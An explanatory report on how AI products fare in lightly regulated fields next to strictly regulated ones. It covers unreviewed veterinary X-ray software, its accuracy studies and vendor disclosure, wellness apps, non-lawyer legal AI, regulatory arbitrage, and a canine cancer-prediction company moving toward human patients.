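# AI in lightly regulated fields next to strictly regulated professions: animal medicine, wellness apps and non-lawyer legal services

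## How related professions come to have different rules

Many closely regulated professions and products have a counterpart that does similar work under lighter rules. Vets treat animals much as doctors treat people, wellness apps compete with clinical software, and paralegals, form-filling services and other non-lawyers help with problems that lawyers also handle. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) often enter the less regulated field first because they can start selling there sooner and at lower cost. The product's record there sometimes helps regulators judge it, or its successor, under the stricter rules, but sometimes the company is just selling the regulated service without following those rules.

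Chest X-ray software is one example. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared software from the company DeepHealth that marks suspected abnormalities on people's chest X-rays, such as nodules or air around a lung, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). This was a 510(k) clearance, for which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The FDA routinely clears devices this way, including at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A company whose software reads dogs' chest X-rays can skip this step because the FDA requires no premarket submission for devices intended for animals.

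In this comparison, human medicine is the strictly regulated field and animal medicine is the lightly regulated one. A regulatory asymmetry is the difference in rules between two such fields.

### Three layers of rules

Lawmakers can regulate a field through its products, through its practitioners, or through the law that applies after someone suffers harm. Product rules govern what a company may sell. The strictest is premarket review, in which a regulator checks safety and performance before sale. Practitioner rules govern who may do the work. States license doctors, vets and lawyers, and can revoke their licences. Liability and consumer law apply only after something has gone wrong, when an injured customer sues or an agency pursues a company over deceptive claims.

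Two fields may differ at one layer and agree at another.

| Pair | Product, before sale | Practitioner | After harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and animal medicine | Strict for people, light for animals | Strict for both: doctors and vets need licences | Stricter for people: courts usually treat an animal as property, which limits damages |
| Clinical software and wellness apps | Strict for clinical software, light for wellness apps | Strict where a clinician uses the software, absent where a consumer uses an app alone | Consumer law covers both; a malpractice claim needs a clinician |
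| Lawyers and non-lawyer services | Light for both: legal software ordinarily needs no review | Strict for legal advice, light for general information and forms | Lawyers face malpractice claims and discipline; other sellers face mainly consumer law |

A professional licence can also stand in for a product check, as long as the licence holder is responsible for the patient. The FDA explains that American device law leaves room for the practitioner's judgement, so a vet may generally use a human device on an animal. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an imaginary Dr. XYZ, who builds an app that records heart readings through a phone, then gives the app to patients. The agency does not count Dr. XYZ as a manufacturer while the app stays within the doctor's own practice, but it does if the doctor promotes the app to physicians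 elsewhere.

That arrangement comes under strain when software does the practitioner's work and no practitioner is present. The legal pair shows this best, because nearly all of its strict rules govern practitioners. The unauthorised practice of law means doing work reserved for licensed lawyers without holding a licence. *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026) reports a discussion among court officials, lawyers and technology providers about what that means for AI. Stacey Marz, administrative director of the Alaska Supreme Court, described legal advice as applying the law to one client's facts and recommending a course of action. A chatbot can appear to do this. But Marz also said that no uniform definition of law practice exists, and a company selling nationwide has to work with 50 state standards.

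The panel disagreed on whether such rules apply to software. Cathy Cunningham, a legal editor at Thomson Reuters, argued that AI is not a person and so cannot commit the offence. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, replied that a corporation made the AI, and a corporation is a legal person. Player's argument seems better, though Player conceded that nobody knows whether there are any consequences when ChatGPT gives legal advice.

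### Why the label matters

Whether software counts as a medical device in the United States depends mainly on its intended use, the purpose its maker states or implies. The FDA gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app is not a medical device if its maker offers it for general lighting. But device law applies, even if the code is identical, when the maker promotes the app to doctors for examining patients, because its intended use then resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, an instrument for looking into eyes. The hardware makes no difference either, so the agency treats an app that interprets heart tracings on a phone like desktop software that does the same job.

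One AI model can therefore fall under several sets of rules at once. DeepHealth's product runs on a foundation model, trained on large volumes of chest X-rays so that developers can build many functions on it. Imaging Technology News reports that the same model underlies a separately authorised European product that analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year. The American clearance covers software that marks four categories of finding, and a product that used the model to detect something else would raise a new regulatory question. A company that adapted the model for dogs would need no premarket review, and one that sold it as a quiz for medical students would probably not be selling a medical device.

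Under the federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, a maker's wording alone does not settle a product's intended use. Regulators may also infer intent from the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and they may consider a use that the company knows about but never advertises. However, if a device already has clearance, the maker's knowledge that health professionals use it for something else is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. A regulator can therefore weigh a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" against other evidence. Gathering that evidence takes work, so the label carries more weight in practice than the regulation suggests.

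General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are not sold for any particular profession's work, make this harder. The FDA does not treat a phone maker as a medical device manufacturer just because its phones can run medical apps, as long as the company does not market them for medical use. A chatbot company can make a similar argument. The comparison is loose, though, because a phone only runs someone else's medical software, while a chatbot writes the medical answer itself.

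Even a product that meets the definition of a device may escape the rules through enforcement discretion, a regulator's announced choice not to apply a rule it could apply. The FDA in effect sorts health software into three groups. The first is not a device, in part because Congress removed certain functions from the definition in 2016. The second may be a device, and may even be meant for diagnosing or treating disease, but the FDA does not currently intend to enforce the requirements because the software poses a lower risk to the public. The third is software whose malfunction could endanger a patient, and the FDA oversees it. A separate policy, which the agency revised in 2026, covers general wellness products, which are low-risk and meant only to support a healthy lifestyle.

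The difference between exclusion and discretion matters to a company's planning because an exclusion rests on a statute, whereas discretion rests only on the FDA's present intention. The agency announces that intention in nonbinding guidance and can revise it. Makers also do much of the work of deciding which category their products fall into. NIH's *FDAs Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) advises them to document thoroughly how they concluded that discretion covers their product, in case a regulator asks later, though none may ever do so.

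### The case for lighter rules and the case against

The FDA says it exercises enforcement discretion because the stakes are low, which makes sense for a step counter or a diet diary. But if users treat a wellness app's reading as a diagnosis, the app carries the same risk as a diagnostic product.

Others point to a shortage of professionals as a reason to loosen the rules. In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt several types of radiology AI from premarket review. Manufacturers that already held a clearance for a similar product could have sold new ones without a fresh review if they accepted further duties, including monitoring after sale. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 American radiologists by 2033 and put AI's share of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks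 at around 1%, far below its share in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region. Harrison.ai would have gained from the exemption, but a real shortage does mean that delay harms patients too.

In law, the usual argument is access. Many people with a legal problem never see a lawyer, and Butler reports that Player would therefore ask whether a new service improves on "the absolute nothing" they have now. Dyane O'Leary, a law professor at Suffolk University, likewise proposed comparing people who use legal AI with people who have no support. The argument is strong for people who would otherwise have no help, but it fails for customers who would otherwise have hired a lawyer and chose the chatbot because it was cheaper. A company selling to the public will usually have both kinds of customer.

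The FDA denied the Harrison.ai petition on April 1, 2026, and its reasons show why regulators distrust exemptions. Carey reports that the agency had looked at every clearance over several years in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those applications on hold, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results, and many of the applicants already had such a product authorised. The holds suggest that experienced companies regularly submit evidence that an outside reviewer finds inadequate, although they don't prove that the software was dangerous. In a lightly regulated field, no outside reviewer would have checked that evidence.

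The petition had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if such software went wrong. The FDA disagreed, because when software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America added that the exemption would have let new products into clinics, including ones with novel designs, when most imaging models have been trained only on past data and prospective clinical trials remain scarce. These objections apply to any lightly regulated field. Years of sales without complaints are weak evidence of accuracy if nobody has compared the software's answers with what the patient turned out to have.

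### Arbitrage and the boundary problem

Critics suspect a practice that legal scholars call regulatory arbitrage. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010), by the law professor Victor Fleischer, offers a general theory of how parties exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its legal treatment. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) repeats Fleischer's example of a company that would do best to incorporate in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax. The business stays the same and only its legal treatment changes. Fleischer considers the choice rational whenever the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs, but he objects that the practice shifts regulatory costs onto others and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

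Bermuda is a case of choosing between jurisdictions. Pollman, following the legal scholar Annelise Riles, describes a practice closer to the present subject, called categorical arbitrage, in which the law treats two similar products differently and a company arranges to fall into the cheaper category. The internet radio company Pandora did this when it bought an ordinary radio station to lower the royalties it owed. A company that rewrites its marketing so that a diagnostic app becomes a wellness app does the same thing at far less expense. Competition does not remove the advantage. Ordinary financial arbitrage pulls two prices together, but Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage tends to leave equivalent things at different prices because the difference in regulatory cost persists.

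Pollman notes that regulatory arbitrage may prompt invention or alert legislators to an unjustified difference in rules. In a post for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019), Pollman also cites Fleischer's list of what limits it, which includes transaction costs and legal, professional, ethical and political constraints. Professional constraints are probably weak for consumer software, since no licensed person has to risk a career on it.

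The economist Charles Goodhart argues in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective financial rules put regulated firms at a disadvantage to those just outside the regulatory boundary, so business moves outward. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (Brunnermeier, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) explains how this happens. Effective rules usually lower regulated firms' profits, so returns outside look better and customers move there, while regulated firms open offshoots outside to follow them. In a panic the flow reverses, which makes the crisis worse. The paper's historical example is Britain's fringe banks, which financed much of the property boom of the early 1970s from beyond the main controls. When the property market collapsed in late 1973, the Bank of England had to organise a rescue, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks. *Border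 problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) adds that business also escapes regulation by moving between countries.

Displacement is a similar movement of users or firms to a less regulated alternative when rules tighten or a product leaves the market. The comparison with finance needs some care because a medical regulator has to protect each patient, whereas Brunnermeier and colleagues aimed to stop the most important institutions from failing and could accept a good deal of movement out of the regulated sector. They recall that British regulators were relieved when foreign banks financed the Canary Wharf office project in London. If tighter rules on therapy software lead people to use an untested chatbot instead, they may be worse off than before, however sound the rules are for the products they cover.

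### Telling a proving ground from a loophole

A lightly regulated field is a proving ground when a product's results there are recorded and later help in judging the product, or a successor, in the strictly regulated field. It is a loophole when a product gives people the strictly regulated service without meeting the rules for it. Readers can look for the same signs in any pair of related fields.

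A lightly regulated field serves as a proving ground for a strict one only if somebody records how the product performs and publishes the results, including its errors. Sales figures and testimonials do not count. The results must also be relevant to the strict field. Accuracy on dogs' lungs may or may not carry over to human lungs, and success with parking tickets is weak evidence of success with custody disputes. The clearest sign that a field has served as a proving ground is that the product, or one built from it, later enters the strict field under that field's rules.

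A loophole has three signs. First, the customers would otherwise go to the strictly regulated field, and they get the same service or something they reasonably take for it. Second, the label decides which rules apply, so rewording it would change the product's legal position without changing what the product does. Third, the product never moves into the strictly regulated field. This last sign takes time to confirm, because the maker of a product that has been on sale for a year may be preparing to go to a regulator or may have no intention of doing so.

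A product can show both sets of signs. For example, a company can publish careful trial results on a wellness app while its customers use the app as treatment. A product can also show neither set if it serves customers whom the strictly regulated profession never served and produces no data that others could use.

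## Veterinary X-ray software sold without premarket review

US law defines medical devices to include articles intended for diagnosing or treating disease "in man or other animals", so the FDA has authority over software that reads dogs' X-rays. However, the FDA does not require premarket review for animal devices. A company that makes or distributes only animal devices also does not have to register its establishments, list its products with the FDA or report problems after sale. The manufacturer or distributor is responsible for making sure that the device is safe, effective and properly labelled.

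The FDA can still act if a company sells an animal device that is misbranded (for example, falsely labelled) or adulterated (for example, poorly manufactured). But to learn of defects, it relies on voluntary reports from vets and owners. Few reports of missed diagnoses are likely, because an owner may never find out that the software missed their dog's tumour. The X-ray machine in the same clinic is more tightly regulated than the software, since it has to meet federal rules for products that emit radiation.

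The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers only products that a manufacturer intends for use on human beings. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats medical software as high-risk when that regulation both covers it and requires an outside body to assess it, so software for animals does not become high-risk by that route. Canada's medical device rules also exclude animal devices. A manufacturer need not even notify the health ministry before selling a device exclusively for animals, according to *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025), from the American Association of Veterinary State Boards, whose members license vets across the United States and Canada. The Canadian Veterinary Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* warns that companies may therefore sell diagnostic AI with little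 or no evidence behind it.

### Responsibility falls on the vet

The American Association of Veterinary State Boards (AAVSB) holds that veterinary AI is regulated, because licensing boards regulate how vets practise, including how they use AI. It compares software to a scalpel, which veterinary practice laws don't regulate, though they do regulate what a vet does with it. The California Veterinary Medical Board included the association's paper in its July 2025 materials. Ontario's regulator, the College of Veterinarians of Ontario, starts from the same premise in *Use of Medical Devices Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

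The AAVSB rates AI radiology as a medium risk when a vet reviews the result and a high risk when nobody does. Without that review, a board might ask whether the vet, or even the developer, has taken part in unlicensed practice. Vets should be ready to justify agreeing or disagreeing with the software. Each time AI plays a part in a decision, they should explain how the developer trained the product and where its accuracy falls short, then get the owner's written consent. They should also offer an alternative that involves only people.

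A vet usually cannot meet these duties with the information available. A vet cannot tell from one report that the software misses a third of all abnormalities. The AAVSB advises vets to avoid products that do not readily provide performance data, but acknowledges that companies do not typically report such data for veterinary AI. Ryan Appleby, a radiologist at the Ontario Veterinary College, argues in the American Animal Hospital Association's *AI radiology tools in vet med* that informed consent is impossible because vets don't have the facts they would need to give the owner.

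The association also compares AI with "extralabel" drugs, which vets give for a purpose or species that the label does not cover. The comparison makes the software look better than it is. The FDA says the 1994 law on extralabel use applies to approved drugs, so a regulator has examined the drug for at least one purpose, whereas no one has to examine X-ray software at all. The agency also warns that labelling for animal devices may be less developed than labelling for approved animal drugs.

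Professional bodies disagree about who is responsible when the software is wrong. The AAVSB says responsibility lies solely with the vet and the clinic. The American and European colleges of veterinary radiologists write in ACVR's *Artificial Intelligence* that legal responsibility is not yet settled, but that vets will probably bear some of it. The difference may partly come from the AAVSB's role, since its members discipline vets and have no power over software companies. A court hearing a claim for damages could also consider the developer's liability, particularly as the FDA holds manufacturers responsible for safety.

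Even so, lawsuits are a weak replacement for premarket review here. The owner of a dog that died after a missed diagnosis can usually recover little, so neither the vet nor the developer has much financial reason to pay for better testing. The greater risk for the vet is losing their licence, but a software company has no licence to lose. A human specialist who advised on the same X-ray would share professional accountability for the advice, as Brundage (2026) points out in *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*.

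The AAVSB expects that consulting AI could become common practice, and that a vet who did not consult it might then fall below the accepted standard of care.

### What companies disclose

David Brundage, of the University of Wisconsin's veterinary school, tested how much a careful buyer could find out about clinical AI products sold to vets in North America. In November 2025 Brundage searched conference exhibitor lists, business databases, app stores and the web, and found 71 products. Of these, 47 were generative tools (mainly software that writes clinical notes or suggests diagnoses), 19 read medical images and five did other specialised work. Brundage saved a copy of every vendor's website and scored it against a 25-point index adapted from standards for AI in human medicine.

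The index gives one point for each item that a vendor discloses, such as the number of training images, accuracy on an independent set of cases, or known situations in which the product fails. Slogans such as "world-class accuracy" earn no points, nor do percentages without context such as a sample size or a citation. Brundage counted only documents that anyone could read without buying the product, booking a demonstration or signing a confidentiality agreement.

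The average score was 6.4%, and 45 of the 71 products, about 63%, scored zero. Imaging companies disclosed more than companies selling generative tools, but most still published no validation evidence.

| Item disclosed publicly | Imaging products (19) | Generative products (47) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed evidence or accuracy figures | 36.8% | 2.1% |
| Test cases kept separate from training cases | 26.3% | 2.1% |
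| Confidence intervals | 15.8% | 0% |
| Known failure modes | 5.3% | 0% |
| Species, breed, age and sex of training animals | 0% | 2.1% |

The gap in the last row matters more for animals than a similar gap would for people, because dogs vary so much in shape. For example, Brundage says a model trained mostly on adult golden retrievers may fail on an elderly chihuahua. Only one of the 71 vendors published the information a vet would need to judge this risk.

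Even the 36.8% figure probably makes the imaging companies look better than they should. Brundage notes that some of them cite a good study of one condition, such as fluid around the lungs, while selling a package they claim can detect dozens. A vet can't judge from that study how well the package detects the other conditions.

The audit has several weaknesses. Brundage was the only rater, and although rescoring 14 products a week later gave consistent results, this doesn't show that another person would agree. No independent panel has validated the index. Brundage gives the highest unweighted score as 55.6%, but a scale of 25 one-point items can only produce multiples of 4%. The index awards points for basics such as naming the type of model or providing user instructions, so the zeros for 45 products may partly reflect strict marking. These problems make the exact average doubtful, but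 the market would look open only under a very different marking scheme.

A company with a low score may still have tested its product thoroughly but share the results only with customers who sign an agreement. That might be good enough for an individual clinic, but outside researchers cannot check the results.

It is harder to say how much better human medicine does, because Brundage did not score any human products on the same index. But the FDA does see test results for a human X-ray device before it is sold, even if the public never does. Veterinary companies may well make the testing mistakes that Carey reported in human applications, and no reviewer can require them to correct those mistakes before sale.

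Published research is also more thorough for AI used on human X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiography* (Rubini, Di Via and colleagues, 2025) counts 18 published studies of AI for dogs' and cats' chest X-rays. It also describes a randomised trial with 10,476 human participants, in which doctors found treatable lung nodules on 0.59% of X-rays with AI and 0.25% without it. Unlike a test of accuracy on stored images, such a trial measures what happens when doctors use the software.

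The gap is less obvious for generative tools. Much of the note-taking software sold to doctors probably doesn't go through device review either, so the veterinary exemption explains only part of why companies selling generative tools disclose so little. Brundage cites a study that found a 70% error rate in draft notes from such note-taking software, and argues that veterinary companies have gone further by adding diagnoses, urgency scores and treatment plans to the same unreliable kind of tool.

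### How accurate the software is

A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of real abnormalities it detects, and its specificity is the share of normal findings it correctly labels normal. A test can score well on one and badly on the other. For example, software that labelled every X-ray normal would have perfect specificity but zero sensitivity.

*Comparison of radiological interpretation* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent independent comparison of the software with radiologists. A team of economists and vets randomly selected 50 sets of X-rays from a hospital archive, 40 of dogs and ten of cats. Eleven board-certified veterinary radiologists each read about half of them. The team also ran all 50 through SignalRAY, made by the Texas company SignalPET, as it stood in July 2022. More than 2,300 clinics worldwide used SignalRAY, including roughly 5% of American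 practices.

SignalRAY labels each finding normal or abnormal, so Ndiaye and colleagues converted the radiologists' written reports into the same form. The software's accuracy, the share of all findings it labelled correctly, was 0.902, and only one radiologist scored higher. Its specificity of 0.944 was higher than any radiologist's, but ten of the eleven radiologists exceeded its sensitivity of 0.688.

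About 16% of the findings were abnormal, so the table applies the published rates to 1,000 findings of which 161 are abnormal. The "median radiologist" combines the group's middle sensitivity with its middle specificity, so it is not a single person.

| Reader | Abnormalities caught | Abnormalities missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignalRAY | 111 | 50 | 47 | 90% |
| Median radiologist | 133 | 28 | 98 | 87% |
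| Most sensitive radiologist | 153 | 8 | 169 | 82% |
| Anyone who always answers "normal" | 0 | 161 | 0 | 84% |

The bottom two rows show why accuracy is a poor way to rank readers here. The radiologist who missed the fewest abnormalities had the lowest accuracy of the eleven, lower than someone would get by marking every finding normal without looking at the X-rays. Accuracy counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equally bad, and normal findings are five times as common, so readers who seldom report abnormalities score well.

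The table suggests that vets should be wary of relying on SignalRAY to confirm that findings are normal, although Ndiaye and colleagues conclude that it is better at this than at detecting abnormalities. Based on this sample, SignalRAY would label 842 of the 1,000 findings normal and be wrong about 50 of them, or 6%. The median radiologist would be wrong about fewer than 4% of the findings they labelled normal. SignalRAY has an advantage when it reports a problem, because about 70% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 58% of the radiologist's.

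The software also missed abnormalities that most readers agreed on. Ndiaye and colleagues divided the findings on which readers disagreed into low-ambiguity and high-ambiguity groups. SignalRAY detected 58% of abnormalities in the low-ambiguity group and 44% in the high-ambiguity group. Its accuracy in the high-ambiguity group was 70%, lower than the 75% that always answering "normal" would have scored. None of the radiologists reached 75% in that group either.

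### The radiologists' reply

A few months later, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) published a critique, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*. They object first to how the study decided which answers were correct. The study had no biopsies, operations or later outcomes to check against. It counted a finding as abnormal if at least half of the readers, including the software, called it abnormal.

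Suppose five radiologists and the software read an X-ray, and two of the radiologists report an abnormality. The software will be scored as correct whichever answer it gives. If it also reports the abnormality, three of the six readers agree and the official answer becomes "abnormal". If it labels the X-ray normal, only two of the six report an abnormality and the official answer becomes "normal".

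This flaw probably damages the scores more than the ranking. Each radiologist's vote also helped set the answer for the cases that radiologist read, so everyone gained from the same circularity. The more serious consequence is that nobody knows how often the whole group was wrong.

Joslyn and colleagues also argue that fifty cases from one institution cannot represent the range of disease that vets see, and that with 84% of findings normal, software can score well by calling most findings normal. The images appear to have come from a teaching hospital, where staff take better X-rays than those in a busy general practice. The coding rules may also have lowered the radiologists' scores. Radiologists often leave out trivial abnormalities in practice, but the study team recorded a miss when one radiologist left out a trivial abnormality that others mentioned.

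Joslyn and colleagues object to the statistics behind the study's claim that the software beat the median radiologist by more than chance. Ndiaye and colleagues used a test that treats all 16,434 recorded findings as independent, but these came from only 50 cases and the same few readers, so they were not independent. One blurred X-ray could produce dozens of related errors. Ignoring this clustering makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and Joslyn and colleagues recommend methods that allow for it. They add that finding no significant difference between the software and the best radiologist does not show that the two are equal, because a study of 50 cases could easily miss a difference.

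The critics have the stronger argument about method, but none of their objections explains the low sensitivity, and they rely on that figure themselves when they argue that the software is unsuitable for screening. Radiologists sell the service that this software competes with, so their profession has an interest in the outcome, as SignalPET does.

Rubini and colleagues describe three tests of a rival product, made by the California company Vetology. The results depended on the task and the standard used to judge accuracy.

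| Condition in dogs | How researchers established the truth | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (62 dogs) | Radiologists' reading | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Fluid in the lungs from heart disease (481 X-rays) | Not specified in the review | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Lung nodules and masses (56 dogs with disease) | CT scans | 55.4% | 93.7% |

The software did much worse on nodules, and Rubini and colleagues suggest that the tougher standard may be the reason. A CT scan can reveal nodules that radiologists would also miss on an X-ray, so a test that relies on radiologists never counts them. Alternatively, nodules may be harder to see than fluid. The three tests cannot separate the two explanations. In *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making*, Heinlein (2026) reports that the software found nodules in 31 of the 56 affected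 dogs and wrongly reported them in two of 32 healthy ones.

The test for fluid from heart disease also shows how a high accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. The software was right 92.3% of the time, but because few of the dogs had the condition, only 56% of its alarms were correct. If a vet had treated every dog it flagged, 44% of those dogs would have been treated for a condition they didn't have.

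These results describe products as they were several years ago. Ndiaye and colleagues reasonably treat their 2022 figures as a minimum for what current software can do. But SignalPET updates its software continuously without version numbers, so a clinic cannot match a published result to the product it uses. This also makes it hard for anyone outside the company to confirm whether the software has improved or got worse.

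### The vet without a radiologist

Most of this research compares software with radiologists, but many clinics have no radiologist to ask. Ndiaye and colleagues put the combined membership of the American and European specialist colleges at under 2,000. A general vet often has to choose between using software and reading the X-ray alone. If general vets miss more than 31% of abnormalities, SignalRAY could help them even if it performs no better than it did in 2022. The study included no general vets, so it cannot show whether they miss that many.

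Having a vet check the software doesn't guarantee a better result either, because people tend to trust an automated answer even when they have evidence against it, which is called automation bias. Brundage cites research suggesting that specialists working in their own field resist this bias better than generalists using a specialist's tool. Joslyn and colleagues make the same point about general vets, who may lack the training to notice what the software misses.

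Evidence from human medicine suggests that even specialists struggle to use AI assistance well. Ndiaye and colleagues cite a large study in which AI assistance often made radiologists' performance worse, and the best results came from assigning each case either to the software or to a person. The AAVSB's guidance depends on a vet reviewing the software's answer every time. This review makes it clear who is accountable, but given these findings, it may not improve accuracy as much as the AAVSB assumes.

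### Adoption and the profession's view

Surveys show that vets have taken up AI quickly, although most of it is not X-ray software. Digitail, which sells software to veterinary practices, initiated the largest recent survey, *The State of AI in Veterinary Medicine* (2026), and the American Animal Hospital Association administered it. Of 1,730 veterinary professionals in the United States and Canada, 83.7% reported using AI in summer 2026, compared with 39.2% in the 2024 edition. These figures may be too high, because Digitail benefits if AI use looks widespread and people interested in AI may be more likely to respond.

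Other surveys' results vary widely because their questions differ. In a spring 2025 Veterinary Hospital Managers Association poll, 73% of respondents said their hospital used AI in its operations, according to *Working Smarter, Not Harder with AI*, a slide presentation from IDEXX, which sells veterinary diagnostics. A poll of nearly 2,400 members of an online network for vets covered only AI note-taking, whose use rose from 3.5% to 17.5% between July 2024 and September 2025, according to ClinicShift's trade newsletter *48% of vet practices are now using AI*. Li and Lai found that 71% of 455 veterinary professionals in China used AI in mid-2025.

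In the 2024 survey, imaging and record-keeping tied as the most common uses of AI, AAHA reports. By 2026 clinical notes led by a wide margin, and Digitail found that vets were also less satisfied with AI that interprets images and samples than with AI that drafts text. Reliability remained their most common concern, at 67.4%. Nearly a third worked in practices without any AI guidelines, staff training, formal review of tools or person in charge of AI, even though the licensing boards expect each vet to understand the product.

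Doctors use AI about as much as vets do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 American physicians said they used it at work. The two surveys used different questions, but their results don't suggest that lighter device rules have put vets far ahead overall. This is less surprising because both professions use AI mostly for documents and summaries. The exemption matters most for diagnostic products, which vets have been slower to adopt.

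Veterinary radiologists have taken the firmest position against the current products. According to ACVR, the American and European colleges state that no commercial imaging product meets their standards, and that vets should not use AI if its developer hides its methods and its training and test data, or if it cannot be monitored after installation. Taken literally, this means that thousands of clinics should stop using their software. The colleges support developing AI, but they want independent evaluations and a qualified professional involved in every use.

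John Craig, chief executive of the X-ray software company MetronMind, said at an October 2025 panel that eight companies worldwide sold software for reading X-rays, according to Nolen's *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine*. Craig also sits on the American college's AI committee, which had not endorsed any of them. MetronMind marks each report as ready for review, and the vet has to approve or edit it before it becomes final. The American Veterinary Medical Association's task force on new technologies first met in September 2025. VetCT, which employs radiologists to read X-rays remotely, has called for developers to regulate themselves, according to VetSurgeon's *Teleradiology provider calls for stringent self-regulation of diagnostic imaging AI*. Brundage considers self-regulation insufficient and proposes standard disclosure labels and independent accreditation.

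### Links with human medicine

Nolen reports that Craig called radiology the proving ground for AI in veterinary medicine, meaning that vets first tried AI there. This doesn't mean that results from animals have helped anyone judge a product for people, and Brundage's audit doesn't describe any animal X-ray product that a company later took through review for use in people.

More AI seems to move from human medicine to veterinary medicine than the reverse. Rubini and colleagues observe that developers train and validate medical AI mainly on large human databases, while veterinary collections are usually smaller. There are exceptions, including one study that used about 2.5 million X-rays of dogs and cats. The AAVSB warns that when a vet uses a human device on an animal, the FDA's review of that device will not have covered animals.

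Few of a veterinary X-ray company's results would carry over from dogs to people, because the anatomy is different and the FDA would want evidence from human patients. Some supporting functions might transfer more easily. MetronMind's software, for example, rotates and crops each image and warns the technician about poor positioning, which is a similar problem in any species. A record of diagnostic accuracy would also help, but most veterinary vendors have not published one.

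Veterinary X-ray software does not look like a way around the rules for human medicine either. Its patients really are animals, and a company could not sell the same product for use on people by rewording the label. Weak evidence mainly puts the animals, their owners and the vets at risk. Animal results from ImpriMed, a cancer-prediction company that began with dogs, are more likely to matter to human patients.

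## A cancer-prediction company that began with dogs

ImpriMed, a California company, predicts which chemotherapy drugs will work against a particular dog's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. It has published results from this service and is developing similar predictions for people, so it comes closer than the veterinary X-ray companies to using animal medicine to test methods for human medicine.

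Sungwon Lim and Jamin Koo founded ImpriMed in May 2017 to work on human blood cancers, according to Blotnick, in *How ImpriMed Turned Nine Years in Veterinary Oncology*. Within five months they had a liquid that keeps blood cancer cells alive in the laboratory and another for shipping them. But no clinical samples arrived for the next ten months, because ethics reviews were slow and hospitals had little reason to help an unproven start-up. Patients' medical records were even harder to get than their cells, and the company's bank balance fell to $3,000. The head of another start-up in the same shared office then told Lim how many dogs get cancer, and ImpriMed switched to dogs in 2018. By the time it launched its veterinary service commercially in 2021, it was also researching human cancers again. In September 2024 ImpriMed (2024) announced that it was expanding its services to people.

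Much of this history comes from Lim's account, including the ten months without samples and the $3,000. An outside report supports the middle of the story. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Hopes to Deliver Precision Cancer Medicine to Dogs*, which the news site STAT first published in January 2019, reports that ImpriMed was developing a service for dogs with lymphoma and hoped to sell it from 2020. The company's own research shows that vets were receiving its predictions by June 2020, before the stated launch.

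If Lim's account is right, ImpriMed began with dogs because veterinary clinics could supply both the living cells it needed and a record of what later happened to each patient, not because of device regulation. The lack of premarket review for animal devices probably helped afterwards, because ImpriMed could sell its predictions while still gathering evidence for them.

### How the predictions work

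An oncologist draws cells from a dog's swollen lymph node with a fine needle and sends them to ImpriMed by overnight courier. The laboratory exposes the living cells to 13 drugs and measures how well each one kills them. Researchers call this an ex vivo test because it uses living tissue outside the body.

A drug that kills cells in a dish may still fail in a patient, partly because the body absorbs, breaks down and clears drugs. Lim acknowledged in Pharmacy Times' *From Dogs to Humans* that the company's models contain no data on those processes. ImpriMed therefore adds flow cytometry, which measures the size of individual cells and the proteins they carry, and some of its models also use the patient's age, breed and blood results.

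The company then trains a model on past cases. Its staff read the clinics' medical records and label each treatment a success if the cancer shrank or disappeared, and a failure if it stayed the same or grew. The model learns which measurements tended to accompany success. The first version used data from 463 dogs and covered seven drugs, and later versions used data from up to 842 dogs and covered ten.

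About a week after the sample arrives, the oncologist receives a report with a score from 0 to 1 for each drug. A score of 0.5 means the cancer has a roughly even chance of responding to that drug. The report does not include a recommendation about which drug to use.

### What the dog studies found

The standard first treatment for canine lymphoma is CHOP, a combination of four drugs. In *Predicting Dynamic Clinical Outcomes of the Chemotherapy for Canine Lymphoma Patients*, Koo, Choi and colleagues (2021) looked back at 242 dogs that had received CHOP, sometimes with a fifth drug. They trained models on three-quarters of the dogs and used the rest to test whether the models could predict remission by weeks four, eight and twelve.

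The live-cell test predicted poorly by itself. Koo and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a dog that reached remission above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Models using only the cells' sensitivity to the CHOP drugs scored about 0.63. Adding flow cytometry and patient information raised the best score to 0.893. Age was the most important predictor of remission at twelve weeks, and sensitivity to the CHOP drugs was not among the top ten.

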